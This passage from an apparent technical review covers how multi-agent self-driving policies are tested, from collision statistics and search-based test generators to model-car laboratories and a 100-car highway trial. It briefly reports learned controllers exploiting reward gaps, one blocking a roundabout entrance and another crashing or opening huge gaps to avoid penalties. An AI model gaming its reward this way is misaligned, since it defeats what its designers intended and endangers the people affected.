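Xu and colleagues ran the roundabout simulation with 2 to 50 cars, and their filter prevented every collision. With up to 20 cars, the average speed stayed within 1% of the centralised version's, and with more cars it was at most 5% lower. But each of the five policies drove for only ten seconds with each number of cars, so this was mainly a test of computing time.

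A half-full roundabout may reveal more mistakes than a crowded one, because cars arrive fast and leave gaps that others might try to enter. Adding cars doesn't necessarily make a test harder. With 30 to 50 cars on the road, the car with the most neighbours to consider always had between 9 and 12, because cars in dense traffic drive slowly and cover less distance.

Training and testing both use random seeds. The test seed determines where the cars start and which routes they take. The training seed determines the network's initial weights and which actions it tries, so the same training program can produce a good policy with one seed and a poor one with another. For the ten policies trained with the time-to-collision penalty, Xu and colleagues report 0.86 collisions per kilometre on the familiar map, with a standard error of 0.12. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of ten gives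 a standard deviation of about 0.4 between policies, so one policy could easily have a rate of 0.5 and another 1.2.

Running more tests on one policy gives a better estimate of its collision rate, but doesn't show how often a policy from another training run would collide. Engineers who want to deploy one policy need to test it with many random seeds. If they plan to retrain for every new town, they also need to repeat the training with many seeds.

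### What zero collisions prove

If crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving d kilometres without one is

P(no crash) = e^(−r·d)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

r = −ln(0.05) / d ≈ 3 / d

The recorded traffic in the roundabout study covers 115 kilometres, and the simulated cars that replaced it had no collisions. With d = 115, the upper bound on the crash rate is 0.026 per kilometre, or one crash per 38 kilometres. Xu and colleagues count a crash between two cars twice, so by their measure the bound is one collision per 19 kilometres.

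The study tested ten policies but doesn't state outright whether each drove all 115 kilometres or they shared the distance. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each policy's decisions at the entry, which suggests each one drove the full distance. In that case, the total is 1,150 kilometres and the bound for the group is one crash per 384 kilometres. However, all ten policies would have met the same arrivals on the same roundabout, so this is weaker evidence than 1,150 kilometres of fresh traffic. For any single policy, the bound would still be one crash per 38 kilometres.

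The human crash rates given earlier were one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The table shows how far a fleet has to drive to demonstrate with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than human drivers.

| Human rate to match | Distance with no crash | Distance with one crash |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 74,000 km | 118,000 km |
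| United States | 2.4 million km | 3.8 million km |

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would almost always fail this test, because it would average three crashes over the distance in the first column. A fleet that crashes a tenth as often would have a 74% chance of passing. A fleet therefore has to be much safer than human drivers to be likely to pass.

The comparison is also rough because a simulator counts every touch, while drivers often don't report minor bumps to the police. The national figure includes long stretches of easy motorway, whereas cars at a roundabout have many chances to collide within a few hundred metres. Crashes per thousand roundabout entries would be a fairer measure if engineers could get the same figure for human drivers.

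The time needed to simulate 2.4 million kilometres depends on the simulator. At the speed of Gigaflow, the self-play simulator described earlier, it would take about 20 minutes. A detailed test of complete driving software can take 80 seconds to simulate five cars driving 300 metres each. At that rate, one computer would need about four years to simulate the full distance.

Driving a fleet with the Backup-Horizon filter farther in the original simulator would add little, because the simulator meets all the assumptions of the filter's proof. Breaking those assumptions one at a time is more informative, for example by using weaker brakes, late messages or a more detailed vehicle model.

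### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Engineers can check for conventions that work only among cars trained together by swapping cars between fleets trained from different seeds. At the roundabout, car C might come from fleet 1 and all the others from fleet 2. Five fleets give 20 such mixed groups and five unmixed ones. If the mixed groups have more collisions or longer waits than the unmixed ones, the cars have probably learned such a convention.

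Testers should next vary the number of unfamiliar cars, since one among five may cause no trouble while two may block each other. These should include cars running older versions of the policy, other companies' software, or rule-based drivers, as well as cars that send no messages. The filter's guarantee doesn't cover most of these cars, so testers should pay particular attention to near misses and fallbacks.

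Scripted traffic and replays of recorded traffic can't reveal failures that happen because cars react to each other. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car avoids a car that follows a fixed script. When self-driving software controls both cars and their starting points and destinations stay the same, they collide because each changes its path in response to the other.

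Realistic human road users are harder to simulate because recordings contain few crashes. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train simulated road users on both ordinary driving and real crash data. Their model represents normal and risky behaviour separately, which makes better use of the limited crash data. A simulated driver can behave normally at first and then gradually become dangerous, which is a better test than one that is dangerous from the start.

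There is little published evidence on mixtures of different self-driving systems. Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe with such a mixture and found that CoSafe remained effective. Most other tests with several self-driving cars run the same software on every car, so they can't show how well two companies' fleets would drive together.

### Searching for collisions

Random driving consists mostly of uneventful scenes. A search program instead scores each scene by how close it came to failure, slightly changes the scenes that came closest, and runs them again.

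*Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* describes DoppelTest, a program of this type that Huai, Chen and colleagues built in 2023. It fills a street with cars that each run their own copy of Baidu's Apollo driving software. The program sends every car the exact positions of the others, so it tests the cars' decisions but not their sensors.

DoppelTest describes each scene by listing the cars, their routes and start times, the pedestrians, and the traffic light settings. A genetic algorithm changes items on these lists and combines parts of different scenes. It favours scenes in which road users come close together, paths cross, cars make many different decisions, or something goes wrong.

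In 240 hours on a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California, DoppelTest produced 165 scenes with violations. The researchers checked them by hand and attributed 123 to faults in Apollo, including 83 collisions. In the other 42, a pedestrian had walked into a slow car that had the right of way. The 123 cases involved eight types of fault. The most common, with 41 cases, was reacting too late when another road user changed direction.

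In one collision, car A crossed the centre line to pass car B, which had stopped. Car C was coming the other way and had right of way, so A stopped halfway across the line. C treated A as an obstacle, pulled out to go around it, found B in the way and stopped too. Since C was no longer moving, A returned to its own lane without giving way to B, which was now driving at 10 m/s, and A and B collided.

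For comparison, the researchers spent another 240 hours testing one Apollo car among randomly placed vehicles that drove at constant speed and ignored other traffic. This produced 1,109 collisions, none of which was Apollo's fault. In 1,097 of them, another vehicle hit the Apollo car from behind. A high crash count can therefore result more from how the simulated traffic drives than from how the fleet drives.

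Crashes caused by road users outside the fleet still matter if the fleet could have avoided them or if its braking provoked them. Engineers should record these crashes separately instead of discarding them.

Cavaleri and colleagues argue that a search which rewards failures directly tends to find the same failure over and over. Their program, EVITA, instead favours scenes with many different interactions and as few cars as possible, which makes the failures easier to understand. It compares each car's planned path from one moment to the next and records an interaction when the plan changes noticeably because of another car, a traffic light or a sign.

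On the same street, with the same computing budget, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, while DoppelTest found 30 collisions of 4 types. Collisions counted as different types if they differed in the point of impact, the relative speed or the angle. These types describe how the cars hit each other, not why, so fewer than 14 faults may have caused the 14 types. Even so, the number of types is more useful to an engineer than the number of collisions, because many collisions caused by the same fault may need only one repair.

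### STCLocker: searching for standoffs

Both of these programs were designed to find collisions and broken traffic rules. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, searched for standoffs instead.

Standoffs are hard to detect because a stationary car may be waiting at a red light. STCLocker first looks for cars that have stayed below a set speed, such as 0.01 m/s, for five seconds. It then uses each car's movement before it stopped to predict where the car was heading. If C has stopped and its predicted path conflicts with A's in both place and time, the program records that C is waiting for A. Like CoSafe, it reports a standoff when the waiting cars form a loop.

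If a scene doesn't end in a standoff, STCLocker gives it a score based on how often the paths cross and how close together the cars reach a crossing point. For two cars at the same crossing point, the timing part is

difference in arrival time + speed of the first car + speed of the second car

A low value means that both cars arrive slowly and at almost the same time, so each is likely to wait for the other.

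The program then changes the start times or the routes. For example, if A reaches the crossing point after 12 seconds and C after 8, the program starts A 2 seconds earlier and C 2 seconds later, so both should arrive after about 10 seconds. If the paths don't cross, the program adds a car whose route crosses more of the other routes.

Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems, Roach and OpenCDA, in CARLA with up to about six cars. Roach is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. OpenCDA is a conventional modular system whose cars communicate and follow rules for cooperation. The roads were an intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge, and each search ran for two hours per road. The researchers watched the recording of every flagged case to check whether it was a real standoff. The table gives totals over the four roads, averaged over five repetitions.

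| Search method | Roach: flagged | Roach: confirmed | OpenCDA: flagged | OpenCDA: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 7.6 | 5.4 | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 | 122.8 | 48.2 |

STCLocker flagged 188.2 standoffs in total, compared with 58.8 for DoppelTest, but people confirmed only about half of STCLocker's (94.6). Its advantage was large for Roach but smaller for OpenCDA, where it found 1.7 times as many confirmed standoffs as DoppelTest. With OpenCDA at the roundabout, it did barely better than random scenes (4.0 against 3.4).

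Both the human check and the test for loops therefore matter. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the loop test with a simple timer that flagged stuck cars, the share of flagged cases that were real standoffs fell from 68% to 46% for Roach and from 40% to 20% for OpenCDA. A fleet's test report that relies only on counting cars stationary for more than a few seconds will exaggerate the number of standoffs. The researchers reviewed only flagged cases, however, so the number of standoffs that STCLocker missed is unknown.

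Changing the start times added more flagged cases than changing the routes. For Roach, the program flagged 37.4 cases without the timing changes and 46.4 without the route changes, instead of 65.4. This fits the narrow-street example, where a standoff depends on both cars arriving at the same time.

Surprisingly, the communicating cars had more flagged standoffs than Roach, although the confirmed numbers are almost equal. In one motorway case, a car slowed to join a group behind another car, while that car slowed to avoid it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's fixed cooperation rules are sensitive to the order in which the cars decide. Messages alone evidently don't prevent standoffs if the rules for using them can lead both cars to make the same choice. Neither system came from joint training, so a fleet trained together could do better or worse.

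Engineers could also test the safety filter with a search that varies message delays, braking strength and arrival times to make the backup value as low as possible. The backup value is a convenient score because it falls gradually and turns negative before a crash.

### From failures to real risk

The number of failures a search finds can't serve as a crash rate, since the program looks for trouble on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for this. It gives each test run a weight:

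weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the test

estimated crash rate = sum of the weights of all runs with a crash / number of runs

Suppose C drives around the roundabout while a human driver, H, waits at an entry. In real traffic, H pulls out in front of C once in 10,000 passes, and they crash one in ten times that this happens, so the true rate is one crash per 100,000 passes.

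Now let the simulator make H pull out in half of the passes. In 1,000 passes, H pulls out about 500 times and C crashes about 50 times. The raw crash rate is 5%, which is 5,000 times too high. But each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

50 · 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

or one crash per 100,000 passes, as it should be. The random error is about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 5.3 million passes to be as precise.

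The method gives a wrong estimate if the test leaves out something that happens in real traffic. If C also crashes when H creeps forward, but the simulator never lets H do that, the estimate will miss those crashes whatever the weights. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore mixes dangerous manoeuvres with ordinary ones, in case its prediction of what is dangerous is wrong. It also changes the behaviour of only one surrounding vehicle at a time. Weights multiply over successive decisions, so if many drivers behave unusually for many steps, a few runs with relatively large weights can dominate the estimate.

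Choosing when H should misbehave is a learning problem, and most moments in traffic offer no useful opportunity. Feng and colleagues' *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones. Testing with the resulting simulated drivers was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated driving.

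In October 2026, members of the same group proposed a complete test programme for outside assessors in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The programme combines importance sampling with a test modelled on a driving licence exam, which checks basic skills such as following another car and reacting when one cuts in. They cite a finding that over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Assessors therefore need to test ordinary driving as well as search for unusual failures. Their crash count also includes crashes between other vehicles, such as when a self-driving car's hard braking causes a collision behind it.

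The programme tests a single self-driving car among simulated human drivers. For a fleet, engineers could keep the connected cars' policies fixed and vary only outside conditions, such as human behaviour, arrival times and lost messages. They would need a realistic probability for each of these. DoppelTest, EVITA and STCLocker do not have these probabilities, because they repeatedly generate new scenes from promising ones without calculating how likely those scenes are in real traffic. Engineers can use them to find what to repair, but not to estimate how often the failures would happen.

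Even a correctly weighted estimate depends on the traffic model. If the model in the example assumes that drivers pull out once in 10,000 passes, but real drivers do so once in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulator runs would not correct the error.

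## Testing on model cars

A fleet that does well in simulation may still fail when its motors respond late, its position data is slightly wrong and its cars behave slightly differently from one another. Researchers usually look for these problems on model cars, a tenth to a twenty-fifth of full size, before trying the software on a road.

### Why the cars are small

Researchers test on model cars mainly to save money and space. *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving* (Hyldmar, He and Prorok, 2019) describes how the University of Cambridge's 16-car fleet was built from 1:24-scale toy Range Rovers. Each car took about three hours to build and cost $76, so the fleet cost roughly $1,200. By comparison, the University of Michigan spent $10 million on Mcity, a 13-hectare test site for full-size vehicles.

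Crashes are also harmless. A Cambridge car weighs 450 grams and has a top speed of 1.5 m/s. At that speed, it hits an obstacle with about as much energy as a tennis ball dropped from 90 centimetres. Researchers can let a bad policy crash the cars repeatedly and put them back by hand.

A 1:10 model car has room for a computer, a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with a laser), so it can sense its surroundings and make decisions by itself. Smaller cars carry less equipment, but many more fit in a room. *A Research and Educational Robotic Testbed for Real-time Control* (2021) describes a laboratory with 50 cars in an area of about 6 by 6 metres. These cars have four wheels, suspension and the same steering geometry as ordinary cars.

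### What a laboratory contains

A typical laboratory has a road map on the floor, a positioning system on the ceiling, a radio network and a computer beside the track. In the Cambridge laboratory, cameras track reflective markers on each car and measure its position 100 times a second. The computer runs a separate driving program for each car and sends the car motor commands by radio.

This arrangement makes it quick to try new software, but it gives the cars much better position data than they would have on a road. It also makes decentralised control easier, since the programs that are meant to be independent all run on one machine.

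Other laboratories have the cars do more of the work themselves. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) describes four half-metre-long cars that drive around a figure-eight track at up to 1 m/s. They use a lidar map that the researchers recorded by driving a car around the track manually. A central scheduler decides when each car may cross the middle. If one car goes into backup mode, all four stop. This happened rarely in long test runs, usually because of a flat battery, which few traffic simulators include.

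### Simulation, digital twin, physical cars

*Simulation to Reality* (Klüner, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between realism and cost. Simulation is the cheapest test, full-size vehicles are the most realistic, and model cars come in between. Many laboratories add a digital twin, a simulation of one laboratory and its cars. Engineers fit it to recordings of the real cars and include the cars' delays and measurement errors.

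Testing in this order helps engineers find the cause of a failure. If a policy drives well in the ordinary simulator but crashes in the twin, the cause is something the twin adds, and engineers can switch off the additions one by one without using a physical car. If the policy crashes only in the laboratory, something is missing from the twin.

The drop in performance from simulation to physical cars is called the sim-to-real gap. In *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real*, Candela, Parada and colleagues (2022) list four causes in their laboratory. The simulator's equations are simplified, the positioning system has errors, and cars of the same design behave differently because their parts vary. The simulator also moves the cars in step with its internal clock, whereas real cars may act at different moments.

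These errors can build up in a fleet. Suppose car C's motor responds 0.1 seconds late at 0.75 m/s. C ends up 7.5 centimetres from where its policy would have put it, about a third of the length of a 1:18 car. Car A then reacts to C's unexpected position, with a delay of its own, and C has to react to A, in a situation that neither car was trained on.

### Three cars in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab

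The Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab (CPM Lab) has 20 cars at a scale of 1:18, each 22 centimetres long. A ceiling camera locates them, and a separate computer runs the policies because the cars' own computers are too weak. In 2026, Beerwerth and colleagues measured the sim-to-real gap in the lab for three SigmaRL policies from separate training runs. The policies had been trained only at the intersection but were tested on the whole map, with no further training.

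Three cars drove at a time. Each policy was tested three times from each of three sets of starting positions, for a total of 27 runs of 18 seconds in each environment. The simulation and the twin used the starting positions measured in the laboratory. In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

| | Simulation | Digital twin | Physical cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-to-car collisions per 100 m | 0.37 ± 1.33 | 2.10 ± 2.80 | 4.49 ± 6.26 |
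| Distance driven outside the lane per 100 m | 46.0 m | 38.8 m | 41.1 m |
| Average distance from the lane centre | 5.0 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Average speed | 0.76 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

Three cars cover about 40 metres in a full run, so these rates correspond to roughly 4, 24 and 48 collisions in 27 runs. Scaled by car length, the physical cars' rate is equivalent to about two collisions per kilometre for ordinary cars. The true number of contacts may be higher, because the program counts a collision only if the cars' outlines overlap for at least 0.3 seconds.

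The results vary so much between runs that the overall averages can mislead. In the middle half of the runs, the average was 1.47 collisions per 100 metres in the twin and 2.45 in the laboratory. The collision rate in a typical run was therefore about two thirds higher in the laboratory, and a few very bad runs explain why the overall average more than doubled. If all the runs were independent, the difference between the two overall averages would be 1.8 times its standard error, so it could still be due to chance. The evidence is even weaker because the 27 runs come from only three policies.

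The rise from simulation to twin is clearer, at 2.9 standard errors. However, the reported average for the middle half of the simulation runs (0.47) is higher than the overall average (0.37). That is impossible for a rate that can't be negative and has such a large standard deviation, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The cause of that first rise is hard to identify because the simulation and the twin use different control software. In the simulation, the policy's speed and steering commands act directly on the car. In the twin and the laboratory, a program gets several commands from the policy in advance, predicts where they would take the car, and turns the prediction into a path. A second controller then makes the car follow that path.

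Beerwerth and colleagues attribute the better lane keeping in the twin to this second controller, which smooths out abrupt commands. But the twin also has a different vehicle model, sensor errors and delays, so the experiment can't show which of these changes caused the extra collisions. Putting the laboratory's controller into the training simulator would settle this, but the researchers say it would require a substantial redesign. The twin and the laboratory use the same controller, so comparing them gives a cleaner measure of the sim-to-real gap.

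Some of the bad driving has nothing to do with the hardware. Even in simulation, the cars were at least partly outside their lane for almost half the distance.

Beerwerth and colleagues first tried larger groups, but limited the benchmark to three physical cars because five collided so often that people had to keep stepping in. Five cars form ten pairs that can collide, compared with three pairs for three cars, so the published rates probably understate the problem for larger fleets.

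The benchmark tested the policies without a safety filter. Repeating the runs with one would show how accurate the filter's predictions are when motors respond late and measured positions are slightly wrong.

### A shield on 1:10-scale cars

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, put a safety filter on physical cars. The section on communication covers their system, RSR-RSMARL, which was trained on late messages. "RSR" stands for "real-sim-real". The researchers started with what their 1:10-scale cars could measure and do, built the same limits into the CARLA simulator, and then moved the trained policies to the cars.

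Three simulated cars trained for 200 episodes of 400 steps each. At each step, the policy and the shield received data that was one step old. In the physical tests, the researchers delayed messages by up to 0.3 seconds. The cars drove on a miniature three-lane highway and a two-lane oval, with up to two obstacles. The table shows the number of collisions and the time to finish.

| Road and version | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
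|---|---|---|---|
| Three lanes, shield and messages | 0; 34.2 s | 0; 35.4 s | 0; 36.1 s |
| Three lanes, no shield | 1; 31.8 s | 2; 32.5 s | 3; 33.0 s |
| Three lanes, no messages | 0; 36.7 s | 1; 37.9 s | 1; 38.5 s |
| Oval, shield and messages | 0; 47.6 s | 0; 48.9 s | 0; 49.7 s |
| Oval, no shield | 1; 41.3 s | 2; 42.5 s | 3; 43.1 s |
| Oval, no messages | 0; 54.8 s | 1; 56.2 s | 1; 57.1 s |

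The shield added 2.4 to 3.1 seconds on the three-lane road, or 8% to 9%. On the oval it added 6.3 to 6.6 seconds, about 15%. Across all six situations, it added 27.7 seconds and prevented 12 collisions. That is 2.3 seconds per collision, far less than the delay even a minor crash would cause on a real road.

Messages saved about 2.5 seconds on the three-lane road and more than 7 seconds on the oval. The shield changed 11.4% of commands with messages and 18.7% without them. It often had to step in when a car ahead slowed suddenly and the message about it had not yet arrived.

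These results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Smith and colleagues don't state how many runs each entry covers or report any spread, so each could be a single run. The difference between zero collisions and one could easily be luck. They also don't say whether the clock kept running after a collision, which affects how much time the shield appears to add. And the physical tests didn't include a policy trained without delays, so they don't show how much training with delays helps.

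The shield itself covers only one kind of danger. Its safety margin for car C is

h = distance to the car ahead − c · C's speed − Δ

where c is a time and Δ is a fixed distance. With c = 0.5 seconds and Δ = 0.3 metres, for example, C needs a gap of 1.3 metres at 2 m/s. The formula includes only the car directly in front. If C were entering a roundabout while A approached from the side, this margin would not include A until A was ahead of C. If no manoeuvre passes the check, C makes an emergency stop.

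The accompanying simulation results are difficult to interpret. The full system had no collisions in 50 episodes, while a version called "Robust MARL" had 28. According to the notes below the table, that version has the shield and no communication delay, which should make driving easier. Another row has a different name in the notes than in the table. The descriptions of the policy also conflict, with a list of manoeuvres in the main text and throttle and steering commands in the appendix. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the code to find out what each version did.

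### Cooperative lane changes in Cambridge

The first model-car experiments with fleets used hand-written driving rules. In 2019, Hyldmar, He and Prorok published a comparison of cooperative and self-interested driving that used all 16 Cambridge cars on a two-lane track. After 20 seconds, one car stopped and blocked its lane.

The self-interested cars changed lanes only when they found a suitable gap, and up to five of them queued behind the blockage. In the cooperative version, the other cars treated the place a blocked car had announced as if a car were already there. Throughput rose from 0.245 to 0.330 cars per second, or 35%. With a more aggressive driving style, it rose from 0.277 to 0.393, or 42%, but the standard deviation of the 0.393 figure was more than half its value.

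Some of the gain comes from the cooperative rules letting cars change lanes into tighter gaps, rather than from messages. The comparison uses one 200-second experiment for each version.

Tests on the physical cars also exposed a fault in the rules. In the standard traffic model, a car changes lanes instantly, but a physical car needs room to steer out from behind a stopped one, so the researchers had to add an "escape distance" of up to 24 centimetres, slightly more than a car's length.

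### Noise in training at the Delaware roundabout

In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Vinitsky and colleagues (2019) moved a learned policy from simulation to a 1:25-scale city at the University of Delaware. A group of four cars from the west met a group of three from the north at a roundabout. The policy controlled the first car of each group, and the rest followed a standard driving model. A single network set the acceleration of both lead cars, so the setup was closer to a central controller than to a fleet of independent policies.

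In simulation, the policy learned to slow the western leader so that the northern group could enter first. An early version exploited a gap in the reward, which didn't count cars waiting to enter the simulation. It blocked one entrance completely and let the traffic from the other drive fast. The researchers had to add penalties for standing still and for very low speeds.

The researchers trained one policy with perfect data and another with random errors in its observations and commands. The results on the model cars were as follows.

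| | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard driving model only | 15.7 s | 24.0 s |
| Policy trained without errors | 15.7 s | 20.6 s |
| Policy trained with errors | 14.8 s | 18.7 s |

The policy trained without errors timed the merge badly and caused collisions, some of which grew into pile-ups. The one trained with errors behaved in every trial as it had in simulation, cutting the average time by 6% and the longest by 22%. It probably did better because it couldn't rely on precise timing in training and so left more room.

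Jang and colleagues caution that the test was limited. They averaged three trials for the learned policies but ran the standard model only once, and the cars always started in the same order. They also didn't test observation errors separately from command errors.

### How much randomness helps in Duckietown

Adding errors in this way is a form of domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator during training so that the real world looks like one more variation. Engineers can vary what the cars observe, physical properties such as friction, or how the motors respond.

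Candela and colleagues tested how much variation is best. They used three robots in Duckietown, a miniature city for robotics research, with three parked robots as obstacles. Duckietown robots have two driven wheels and turn by running them at different speeds, so they handle differently from cars. The researchers used MAPPO to train three policies, with no, medium and high randomisation. The robot's steering response varied between 0.8 and 1.2 times its normal strength at the medium level, and between 0.5 and 1.5 times at the high level. The program also varied the strength of the motors and added steering errors.

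Each of the three policies drove 30 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. The policy trained without randomisation scored highest in simulation but lowest in reality. The policy with medium randomisation scored highest on the real robots. High randomisation made the policy slow and cautious, because it had to cope with both robots that barely steered and robots that swerved at the slightest command.

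The best level depends on how the reward weighs safety against speed. The high level led to the fewest collisions and the fewest departures from the track, but the reward also counted speed. A team that cared more about safety could reasonably have chosen the high level.

The researchers also tested a rule-based driver that kept the following distances set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It did worst on the real robots and collided often, because it couldn't adapt when other robots drifted out of their lanes. The learned policies with randomisation earned 1.85 times as much reward on average.

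An alternative to randomisation is to measure the real cars and correct the simulator to match, which is how the CPM Lab's digital twin got its vehicle model. The two methods work well together, because measurement gives a motor's typical delay and randomisation then needs to cover only the remaining differences between cars. For a fleet, it makes sense to draw separate values for each car, since otherwise all the simulated cars would be equally slow or quick.

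### A roadside lidar in miniature

Newer laboratories can test situations that these experiments left out. Bae, Lee and colleagues built CIVAT, a 1:15-scale testbed that includes a roadside unit with its own lidar and computer (*Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, 2025). The unit cost about $10,000, and each car about $1,500.

The roadside lidar lets researchers study mixed traffic without giving the coordinator perfect data about every car. In one test, four connected cars met a fifth that sent no messages and represented a human-driven car. At first the fifth car could have gone straight or turned left, so the roadside computer stopped all four connected cars. About two and a half seconds later, the fifth car's position showed that it was turning left. The others continued after it had crossed.

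The lidar missed a connected car at one point, but the computer still had the car's position from its messages. The lidar also detected a car that wasn't there, and the computer discarded the detection because no unconnected car had been near that spot a moment earlier. As published, that rule could also discard a real car that has just come into view, so a version for real roads would need a safer way to register cars when they first appear.

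The whole process took 32 milliseconds on average and 40 at most, well within the 100 milliseconds between commands. But the tests were demonstrations, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, hand-written priority rules and no repeated trials. The connected cars still got their positions from ceiling cameras, and Bae and colleagues have not yet included late or lost messages.

### Real robots among virtual cars

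Even a large laboratory has a limited number of cars, so Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026) add virtual ones in *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*. Every physical robot has a copy in the CARLA simulator that follows its measured position. The robots and the virtual cars share one road, exchange messages and react to each other. Each robot receives camera images from its copy, so it brakes in the laboratory if a virtual car cuts in front of the copy.

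Researchers can therefore stage dangerous encounters without damaging anything, add rain or fog, and test more cars than they own. They can also use data from the robots for further training. Ahmad and colleagues took a barrier-based controller that had learned its settings in simulation and ran it on 12 vehicles, five of them physical. After two short rounds of further training, it scored about as well on the robots as it had in simulation.

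In tests with 5, 10 and 12 vehicles, every vehicle then reached its destination without a collision. Success rates were between 50% and 77% for controllers with fixed settings and for a standard driving model. The learned settings beat these alternatives, but the comparison leaves out the controller as it was before training on robot data, so it doesn't show how much that training added. A roadside computer, rather than the cars, decided the order at every merging point.

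Mixed reality still leaves a sim-to-real gap in its virtual parts, because the virtual cars move according to CARLA's equations and the camera images are computer graphics.

### Speed, braking and time don't shrink together

A model car can't match a full-size car in every respect at once. For example, a CPM Lab car averages 0.73 m/s in the benchmark and can brake at up to 5 m/s². There are two obvious ways to convert these figures to full size. The first multiplies all lengths by 18 and leaves time unchanged. The second also multiplies time by √18, or about 4.2, which keeps accelerations the same.

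| | Model car | Full size, same time | Full size, stretched time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.73 m/s | 13.1 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
| Braking | 5 m/s² | 90 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Time between commands | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.42 s |

If time is kept the same, the model cars represent city traffic moving at 47 km/h, but with brakes 15 times as strong as the 6 m/s² assumed earlier for full-size cars. A model car stops within about 5 centimetres, a quarter of its length, whereas a full-size car at that speed needs 14 metres, or three car lengths. A policy that brakes far too late could therefore pass every laboratory test. If time is stretched, the brakes are realistic, but the traffic moves at only 11 km/h and each car gets a new command only every 0.42 seconds.

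Software can correct part of this. *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms* (Xu, Betz and colleagues, 2025) mentions a translation layer that adjusts commands so that a small vehicle behaves more like a large one. For a 1:18 car, limiting braking to 6 / 18 = 0.33 m/s² would give the right stopping distance at the first conversion. Bae and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which model vehicles behaved much like full-size ones when researchers followed scaling laws. Bae's team printed their own road on a surface with friction similar to that of asphalt.

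Tyres, suspension and weight are harder to imitate. *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that model cars seldom reproduce changing loads or worn tyres, and that laboratories rarely include breakdowns or traffic incidents. The bicycle model also leaves out the way a full-size car leans and shifts its weight when it brakes in a bend.

Sensing and communication also differ between the laboratory and the road. Ceiling cameras keep every model car in view all the time, while glare, dirt and trucks can block the view from a car on the road. Satellite positioning is hard to test in a small laboratory, partly because equipment packed closely together can interfere with the signal. Radio links are more reliable within a room than on a street with many other transmitters.

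### Which conclusions carry over

Beerwerth and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found model cars well suited to testing motion planning and communication software, but poor at representing interactions with the surroundings. A program that mixes up two cars' messages, misses its deadline or lets two cars wait for each other forever will probably do the same on full-size vehicles, because these faults don't depend on the tyres.

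If one version of a policy does better than another on the same model cars, it can also do better on full-size cars. Training with random errors helped in Delaware and in Duckietown, with different robots and training methods, so it is likely to help elsewhere. Messages improved traffic flow in both the Cambridge experiment and the tests by Smith and colleagues. The size of such gains is much less certain to carry over. A shield that reduces performance by 15% on a miniature oval could reduce it far more on a road, where cars need longer to stop.

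Collision rates, stopping distances and comfort measurements from model cars don't carry over to larger vehicles. A fleet may avoid every crash in the laboratory only because it has strong brakes and perfect position data. Cheap motors can also make a sound policy look bad. Engineers can investigate a laboratory crash by replaying it in the digital twin with ideal motors and exact positions. If the cars still collide, the policy or its control software probably needs repair before anyone tries it on a larger vehicle.

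## Full-size trials and the decision to deploy

Engineers need full-size cars to find out how a fleet performs with real brakes, real radio links and drivers who aren't part of the experiment. They also need a way to decide after each trial whether the evidence is good enough to go further.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, a research group called CIRCLES sent 100 Nissan Rogues into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The group wanted to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic stops and restarts for no obvious reason. A car that leaves a larger gap and slows down early can absorb part of a wave, so the drivers behind it brake less and use less fuel.

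Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained the controller with single-agent PPO, as they describe in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. In their simulator, the first car replayed a speed recording from a real drive on I-24, followed by the controlled car and then 24 simulated human drivers. The first reward penalized only the controlled car's fuel use and acceleration, and the policy learned to open huge gaps or crash to avoid further penalties. The simulated crashes stopped once the researchers also counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind and made the policy look further ahead.

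On the road, the controller set only the maximum speed and the following gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds) on the car's factory-built adaptive cruise control. It could not steer or brake directly. The factory system measured the distance to the car ahead and did the braking, so it served as the safety filter. The learned policy didn't receive that distance, only a signal that there was a car within about 80 metres.

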